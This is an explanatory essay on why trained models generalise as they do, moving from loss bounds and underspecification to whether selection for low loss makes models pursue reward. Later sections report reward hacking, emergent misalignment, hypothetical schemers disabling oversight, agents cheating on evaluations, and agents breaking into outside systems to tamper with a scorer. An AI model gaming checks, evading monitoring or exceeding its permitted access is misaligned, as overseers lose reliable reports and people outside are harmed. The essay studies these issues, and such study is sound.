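The argument fails if $\pi$ is compared with the best weights for a network of limited size, because that network may do worse than $\pi$ on some inputs, making the excess negative there. An excess of −1 on half the inputs and 1.02 on the other half also averages 0.01, yet half the inputs have an excess above 1.

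A developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$, because the measured loss includes an unavoidable part. In the earlier example with a 70% and a 30% case, even the best forecast had a log loss of 0.61. Likewise, a developer who measures a language model's loss at 1.6 per token can't tell from that figure how much comes from the model's errors and how much from the unpredictability of text.

### From the sample to the distribution

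The inequality requires the excess population risk. If we use the training average instead, it bounds only the share of training examples with a large excess loss, and that share is zero for a network that has memorised the training set.

Held-out data, which had no influence on the network, can be used to bound the population risk. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the population risk is at most $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ above the average loss on $n$ independent held-out examples. This margin is about 0.012 for 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million.

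Another method uses the training sample itself but requires that the network fit into a small file. Only $2^K$ different files have $K$ bits, so a large enough sample gives a reliable average for all of them at once, including whichever one training produces. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between the two risks is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}}$$

with 95% confidence. A file of a million bits and 100 million independent examples give a gap of at most 0.06. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate compression bound to obtain the first informative guarantees for pre-trained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived bounds that tighten as models and their training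 data grow together. (The earlier theorem about population and sampled optima does not supply this step, because it concerns a nearby solution rather than the weights a run produces.)

### Rare and missing inputs

Even knowing the population risk exactly leaves some behaviour unconstrained. Two policies that differ only on inputs of zero probability have the same risk, although a network still produces outputs for those inputs.

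Rare inputs have almost as little influence. An input type with probability one in a million is absent from 100,000 independent samples with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

If one input in a million is of a certain type, a training set of three million samples still has a 5% chance of containing none of that type. If the loss is at most 1, getting the type completely wrong adds only a millionth to the population risk. A held-out test would not detect the failure either. A network that answers 10,000 test examples correctly could, at 95% confidence, still be wrong on 0.03% of inputs, which is 300 times the share of this type. But a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive about ten inputs of this type daily.

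Models' predictions agree less on rare material, even when the models are trained on the same data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones.

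A developer can estimate some rare risks by extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a harmful response, then uses the upper tail of those probabilities to predict the worst cases among many more queries. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which may be false if users put the model to new uses or attackers adapt to it.

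### When the distribution changes

Let $P$ be the training distribution of inputs and targets, and $Q$ the distribution in use. Their total-variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the loss varies over a range $B$, then

$$|R_Q(\pi) - R_P(\pi)| \le B\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Turning $P$ into $Q$ requires moving a share $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ of the probability from some examples to others, which changes the average loss by at most $B$ times that share. Log loss has no upper limit, so the bound is useless for it unless the model's probabilities stay above some fixed positive value.

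Suppose the task is to sort pictures of circles and squares by shape. In training, 99% of circles are red and 99% of squares are blue. One classifier uses shape and the other uses colour, so they disagree on 1% of the pictures. If someone then assigns the colours at random, they disagree on half. The share of pictures with the unusual colour rises from 1% to 50%, so the total-variation distance between the training and new distributions is 0.49.

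| Classifier | Error in training | Highest error the bound allows after the change | Actual error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Colour | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The bound is exact for the colour classifier and far too pessimistic for the shape classifier. It uses only the training error and the distance between the distributions, and neither shows which feature a classifier uses. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits the simplest bound of this kind to Ben-David and colleagues (2010) and calls it over-pessimistic because it ignores restrictions on what the classifier can compute.

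The colour classifier also shows that the guarantee from near-optimality can be exact, since it has an average excess of 0.01 and an excess of 1 on 1% of inputs. Without any unusually coloured pictures in training, both classifiers would have zero error, and no amount of such data could separate them. In an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network that had learned to distinguish stars from moons turned out to be using their location in the image. (Models that competently pursue an unintended goal are a separate and more serious possibility.)

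### Equal on held-out data, different under stress

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 per day with a period of 2 days. But in the standard equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second.

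D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practice by training models repeatedly with small changes, usually only a new random seed. They then compared the models on held-out data and on stress tests, which probe a specific kind of behaviour.

| Task | Models | Held-out result | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
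| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0–96.5% accuracy | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations: 0.26–0.51 |
| Judging sentence similarity (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human scores: 0.87–0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations: 0.3–0.7 |
| Detecting eye disease in retinal images | 10 | Little variation | Wider variation on an unfamiliar type of camera |
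| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | Precision-recall score of 34.6–36.6 | Worse and more varied after changes to test times and laboratory tests |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 | Little variation on British patients | Much wider variation on non-British patients |

Held-out performance did little to predict the stress results. For the genetic predictors, the rank correlation between them was only 0.135. Evidence from a skin-disease classifier was weaker, because chance could explain the variation between models within three of the four skin types analysed. The variation within the fourth appeared more systematic.

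These failures differ from those caused by a misleading feature that lowers the training loss. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier trained on such photographs does better if it uses the marks, and every near-optimal classifier would share the defect. Underspecification instead makes similarly trained models differ. In the kidney task, a model trained without the time of day predicted held-out cases equally well, so a model did not need to depend on time to perform well.

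Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy on the photographs by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points, so the seed does not explain most of the drop. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing little more than the seed underestimates the range of models that could have done equally well on held-out data.

### Language models with nearly equal loss

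Recent experiments found similar differences between language models. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models using either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or a modified procedure also called Nexus. Pre-training minimises the average loss over many sources of text. At the minimum, the gradients from different sources cancel, but each source on its own might favour quite different weights. Nexus takes several small steps on successive minibatches and passes the total movement to AdamW. Because it computes each new gradient at the weights reached by the previous step, the total movement favours weights where the gradients from different sources agree.

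| | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The difference in loss is tiny. For comparison, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds for a smaller, 300-million-parameter model. The benefit was less striking at 1 billion parameters, where the average rose by 1.7 points and the GSM8K score by 2.

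A model with a lower pre-training loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a billion-parameter model reached a pre-training loss of 2.609 with weight decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with weight decay of 1.0. After both versions were fine-tuned on reasoning tasks, the one with weight decay of 1.0 was noticeably better.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the effect of the random seed in 278 small transformers. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught them to compute angles between lines joining cities, using only groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test groups mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere.

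Final pre-training losses lay within a 5% band, but the best test accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Differences in loss explained only about 17% of the variation in that accuracy. The median model reached 89% on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, so ordinary held-out accuracy did not show which models would handle the mixed groups.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to match a good model's activations raised their test accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to match its next-token probabilities left it near 7%. Two models can therefore make similar predictions on the pre-training text and still respond very differently to the same further training. The city task is artificial, but matching activations also improved generalisation in language models with 160 million and 410 million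 parameters.

### What decides between solutions of equal loss

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. For example, suppose the earlier linear policy, with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is now trained on a single example with input $(2,1)$ and target 5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so $w_1$ changes twice as much as $w_2$. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified relative of Adam, changes both weights by the same amount.

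| Method and starting weights | Final weights | Output for (2,1) | Output for (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0,0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Sign method from (0,0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (0,3) | (0.8, 3.4) | 5 | −2.6 |

All three solutions have zero loss, a zero gradient and a zero costate, so they all satisfy the conditions for an optimum. We cannot predict the output for $(1,-1)$ from those conditions alone, and also need to know the starting weights and the update rule. A small penalty on the squared weights would favour $(2,1)$, but the developer would then be minimising the loss plus that penalty.

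Mathematicians have worked out the implicit bias of some simple models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews results for linear classifiers trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. With certain losses, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, while adaptive methods can reach different solutions. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that developers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed.

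The architecture and the initial weights also affect which features a network relies on. *Neural Redshift* (2024) trained small networks on images in which both a handwritten digit and a coloured band predicted the target. The networks' reliance on each feature varied with the activation function and the scale of the initial weights. They learned the colour more easily when that scale was small, and the digit more easily when it was intermediate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes cases in which networks relied on one feature over another that was equally or more predictive.

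Data order also affects behaviour, and its effect can depend on the initial weights. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other initial weights. Explaining why one run did well would therefore require tracing how it developed during training.

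### How far broad data and scale narrow the gap

Broad training data can rule out many solutions that narrow data leaves open. Suppose no input is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in training, and the correct answers stay the same. Since the excess is never negative, its average in use is at most $w\varepsilon$. In the example with circles and squares, random colours made the unusual pictures 50 times as common, so an excess of 0.01 in training could become 0.5. If 10% of the training pictures had the unusual colour, $w$ would be only 5, and the same training excess could become at most 0.05. The colour classifier would also have a training error of 10%, so it would no longer be near-optimal.

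Larger models can help by lowering $\varepsilon$. But if someone only asks about a type of input with probability one in a million, $w$ is a million, and the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training data matters more than other choices. It used more than 6,000 saved versions of language models to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to standard test questions. Changing the training data substantially altered the relation between the two losses. Model size, context length and common optimiser settings had almost no effect, and architecture had little. For example, a transformer and a Mamba model of about 420 million parameters, both trained on the web corpus C4, had average test losses of 4.78 and 4.75.

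However, averages can hide differences on individual tests. When the same two designs were trained on another corpus, FineWeb-Edu, both reached a loss of 2.90 on its held-out text, but their losses on a set of easy science questions were 5.73 and 5.27. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tried only conventional optimiser settings and acknowledge that a different strategy might change the relation between losses. The Nexus result may be such a case, but it is also compatible with a close relation, since the loss on GSM8K fell by only 0.032 when the score rose by 15 points.

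Evidence from different random seeds supports the same conclusion for ordinary performance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 pre-training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found largely consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. Fehlauer and colleagues found that after diverging early in training, larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did.

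Greater scale can reduce or increase the variation between training runs on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images. On pixelated photographs, its average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

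## Does selection for low loss make a model pursue low loss?

Selecting a model for low loss does not by itself make it pursue low loss. The training loss depends only on the model's outputs, and a network can produce low-loss outputs without aiming at anything, or while aiming at something that coincided with low loss in training. Some models may still come to aim at low loss. Most of the recent language-model experiments that bear on this question fit more than one explanation.

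### Three claims

Someone who says that a model "minimises its loss" may mean any of three things:

1. Training minimises the loss: gradient descent changes the weights so that the average loss on the training data falls.
2. The trained model acts as if it minimised the loss: its outputs are the ones that would score well, even on inputs unlike those in training.
3. The model represents the loss, or a reward, and aims at it: it chooses an output because it predicts that this output will score well.

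Training can minimise the loss without producing a model that acts as if low loss were its goal. The classifier that sorted shapes by colour had an error rate of 1% in training, but it would get half the pictures wrong if the colours were random.

A model can produce outputs that minimise the loss without aiming to minimise it. Suppose the loss for output $a$ on input $x$ is $(a-2x)^2$. One network multiplies $x$ by 2. Another computes $(a-2x)^2$ for each candidate output in a fine grid and returns the candidate with the lowest value. The two networks give practically the same output for every input, so we cannot distinguish them by any loss computed from their outputs.

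Even the searching network uses its own copy of the loss rather than the developer's. If the developer changes the loss so that the right answer is $3x$, but does no further training, both networks still return $2x$. A network that pursued the developer's loss would need information about how its outputs will be scored, and its outputs would have to change with that information.

### Networks that optimise

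*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The searching network meets this definition. A bottle cap does not, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in the bottle, because the cap itself runs no search.

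"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls gradient descent the base optimiser and the loss or reward the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the network is a mesa-optimiser and its objective is a mesa-objective. In the language of control, a mesa-optimiser is a policy that solves its own control problem, with its own cost, whenever it acts. Such networks are possible in principle. TreeQN, a game-playing system, has a tree search built in by its designers, and researchers have shown that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms through training.

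Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. It only has to lead to good performance in training, so it can differ from the base objective outside training. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze and every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned the second objective would navigate competently to the wrong place.

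This argument shows that the outcome is possible but not how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. They also assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Their third term, the behavioural objective, is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Every system has one, since we can always define an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. Attributing an objective to a network is informative only if it lets us predict behaviour we have not yet seen.

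### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that kept its skills in a new environment but appeared to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. It was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but was placed randomly during testing. In testing, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level.

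The success rate alone would not have shown this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

Varying the coin's position during training reduced the problem, and placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But how much variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

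Two further experiments produced different substitutes for the intended goal:

| Training | Test | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Open chests with keys; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the first of these tests, it is debatable whether the agent went wrong, because the training reward fits both "reach yellow things" and "reach lines". In the second, keys had been scarce during training, so they were almost always worth collecting.

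To call any of this a misgeneralised goal, Langosco and colleagues need a way to tell a goal-directed policy from a mere habit. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,q(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,q(d).$$

The first sum runs over rewards $R$ that an agent might be optimising, and the second over fixed policies $d$; $q$ gives their prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the fixed-policy explanation does.

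Whether a policy counts as goal-directed can depend on the priors. Suppose an agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. The goal "reach the end" would produce this path with probability 0.5, and "get the coin" would produce it with probability 0.01. With equal priors on the two goals, the agent explanation gives $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.255$. Suppose also that the only fixed policy that fits is "go right and jump over obstacles", which produces the path with probability 0.9. If this fixed policy has a prior of 0.2, the device explanation gives 0.18 and the agent's behavior counts as goal-directed. If the prior is 0.4, the device explanation gives 0.36 and the behavior counts as a habit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

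The CoinRun experiment therefore shows that a policy selected for a reward need not act as if it maximised that reward. It doesn't establish whether the agent searched internally for a way to reach the right-hand wall.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policy-gradient reinforcement learning will not normally make reward an agent's primary goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

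In the policy-gradient formula, the reward determines how much more likely an action becomes, but the network need not receive the reward as an input. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training cannot have strengthened that motive.

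Training selects agents with high reward, but it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, selecting for reward also selects for tidying. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their goal. This comparison shows that selecting agents for something does not guarantee that they will pursue it, but it does not estimate how often a trained network would pursue reward.

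He also expects that a capable agent that cares about tidying would avoid pressing the button, because doing so might change what it cares about. If a policy presses the button with probability one in a billion at each step, the chance that it discovers the button by accident in a million training steps is only about 0.1%. However, updates on other actions can make pressing more likely. An agent that had learned on many tasks to look for whatever raised a recorded score might press the button at its first opportunity.

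In the discussion under Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should over time favour models that pursue reward. Steve Byrnes replied that the agent might come to value task completion first, while task completion and reward still coincide, and later avoid experiences that would change that value. Christiano considered this plausible only if reward matched task completion perfectly. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that with human ratings, a model could almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater would like.

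Suppose raters prefer a wrong answer on 2% of tasks, and the reward is 1 for the answer the rater prefers and 0 otherwise. A policy that always solves the task gets an average reward of 0.98, while one that predicts the rater gets 1. Training therefore pushes the policy away from pure task completion. But a policy that solves most tasks and has learned which kinds of error raters overlook also gets 1, without any general aim of pleasing them. Christiano's argument explains why flawed rewards produce flawed behaviour, but to show that training produces a policy with that aim, it needs a further premise about which policies gradient descent finds most easily.

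Pre-trained language models are a harder case for Turner's argument than the robot. Their pretraining data includes text about reward, graders and tests, so they may already produce reasoning about the score before reinforcement learning starts, and a reward could strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted that the essay did not analyse this situation.

Part of the dispute is about words. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, replied that their 2019 paper already contained the basic point. Turner responded that the paper still called the reward function an "objective", which in his view obscures what a reward does to the weights.

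### Selection by consequences

The behavioural selection model treats reward-seeking as one hypothesis among several. It considers "cognitive patterns", meaning the computations that drive a model's choices, and asks which of them cause actions in training that lead training to preserve those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that could do equally well:

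- Fitness-seekers aim at influencing the deployed model's behaviour, or at something that leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek to survive training because deployment would help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together score well, such as a tendency to hard-code the answers to tests and another to flatter users.

A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can all behave identically in training, including the same reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer did not intend). After training, they would behave differently. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways of raising its score, a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently, and a schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance.

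Motivations that produce the same behaviour have the same training loss, so something other than loss must determine which one the model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously.

A single goal that applies to every task is simple, and training would reinforce it on every task. Aiming at reward also avoids the extra reasoning that a schemer needs to connect reward with its long-term goal. That reasoning might disappear if training never uses it.

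The same reasons apply to close relatives of reward-seeking. In basic policy-gradient training, each action is strengthened in proportion to its return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Suppose an action costs 1 now and brings 1.5 at the next step. It raises the total reward by 0.5, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it lowers the return by 0.25. A model that sought total reward would take the action, and one that sought return would not, although training would favour the second. When a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end of a task, the two models behave identically.

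These arguments depend on assumptions about what is simple for a network, which nobody has measured. Since gradient descent never compares fully formed motivations, the motivation it produces may also depend on what the network could already do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioral selection model omits the effects of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations.

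### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments show that rewarded outputs can affect behaviour far from the training task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing insecure code, the models gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

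Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that linked this "emergent misalignment" to reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning. The problem can therefore arise without datasets that researchers write to provoke it.

A model can write insecure code and still answer other questions politely, so the loss on code does not explain hostile answers to unrelated questions. The educational framing suggests that the context of an output matters as well as the output itself. Inoculation prompting uses this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer trains on the same answers and leaves out the instruction when people use the model.

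In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in all-capitals Spanish. Without an added instruction, the model went on to use both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

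They also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a similarly worded prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on four kinds of flawed data. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour.

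| Unwanted behaviour | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Make the code work only on that test | More correct solutions and less hacking | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambience | Rate those reviews higher | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
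| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Behave as if the user is correct | Most such instructions reduced agreement | 0.57 |
| Toxic replies | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced toxicity | 0.69 |

The correlation for code comes from Mixtral. It could not be calculated for the main Qwen model, which did not follow the instructions before training. The method was sensitive to wording. Replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one instruction made the method much less effective.

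### Why the context changes what a model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the unwanted answer less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. A model with two weights illustrates this. Let the log-odds of hacking a test be

$$z = b + wc,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $b$ is the general tendency to hack, and $w$ is the effect of the instruction. Suppose $b$ starts at −3, and every training answer is a hack. With the instruction present, each gradient step raises $b$ and $w$ by the same amount, in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of hacking. Training stops when $p$ reaches 98% on the training prompts.

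| Instruction in training | Initial $w$ | Hacking on training prompts, before | Hacking on training prompts, after | Hacking without the instruction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 98% | 98% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 5% | 98% | 61% |
| Asks for the hack | 5 | 88% | 98% | 11% |

Every row has the same training answers and final loss, but the general tendency has to rise only a little when the instruction already accounts for most of the hacking. This is consistent with the finding that stronger instructions usually give better protection. It also fits preliminary evidence from Wichers and colleagues that protection may weaken with longer training, since $b$ continues to rise.

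The model still hacks 98% of the time when the instruction is put back in the prompt. Real models show a similar weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and found misaligned answers under several prompts after training, one of them benign. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that the original instruction, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back. Inoculation can therefore confine a behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

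Reinforcement learning adds another mechanism, because if the prompt permits a hack, a model that aims to follow instructions can use it and earn full reward. Training then no longer favours models that disobey. However, Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. A reader of Golechha and colleagues' experiments noted that the "please hack" prompt led to the highest average misalignment, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's results, but cautioned that most of the rates were low and the error bars fairly wide.

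### Models that attend to their score

The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

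The cheating was frequent enough to make the capability measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
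| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. It cautions that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate does not measure a fixed trait of the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into outside systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the agents' reasoning. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They had mistakenly concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would fail them for obvious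 cheating. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The mistake is good evidence that passing the scorer was at least an intermediate goal for these agents. They changed their plans to suit what they believed about the scorer, so they represented it and used that representation when choosing what to do. A policy that only repeated moves that had scored well would have been unlikely to respond to a description of a scorer in a paper.

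This does not show that a good score was the agents' final goal. An agent may want a good score because it thinks passing the test is its assigned task, because training has strengthened a general habit of getting past obstacles, or because the score would serve another goal. Its written reasoning may also leave out the real reason for its choice. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. But agents that had seen an answer by cheating believed they were already disqualified, so some may have thought they had little to lose by ending their runs.

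The investigation covered about a week of activity and did not look at how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants future investigations to examine the "motives" behind such incidents and how they arise from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

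More examples of familiar reward hacks would not settle the matter, because several motivations predict them equally well. A useful test has to separate the score from the task and from habits that training has already rewarded. Idealised models would respond as follows:

| Test | Aims to complete the task | Aims at its current score | Has habits that scored well | Schemes for later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
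| An unfamiliar way to score without doing the task | Does the task | Takes it | Probably misses it | Does whatever it expects will get it deployed |
| New information about the scorer, with the task unchanged | Changes little | Adapts to the new scorer | Changes little, unless training included similar cues | Adapts if this affects its deployment |
| A credible offer of control over its own reward | Does not use it | Sets the reward to its maximum | No consistent response | Declines if misbehaviour would prevent deployment |

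The second test could use pairs of identical tasks whose descriptions differ only in how the scorer works. If the model's choices follow the description even when it is false, they depend on a belief about the score. To find out whether the model values the score for its own sake, the tester would also have to make a high score useless for completing the task or achieving anything else.

Redwood Research calls the third kind of test an "honest test". The developer truthfully offers the model control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it will not be deployed as a result. But the model may not believe the offer. If it expects the developer to interrupt the test and train against its choice, it may decline even if it cares about reward.

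Developers can also keep a high-quality check out of training and use it to look for hacks that the training reward missed. This can reveal misaligned behaviour, but either a reward-seeker or a schemer might produce it. Researchers could get further evidence from inside the network. If they found an internal prediction of the score, and changing it changed the model's choice, they would know that the prediction affects the choice. They would still need to find out whether the model sought the score for its own sake.

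Using any of these tests as a training signal weakens the test, because training can then select for passing it. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt enough to detect. It would worry more if later models showed far less tendency to cheat, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says a conventional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
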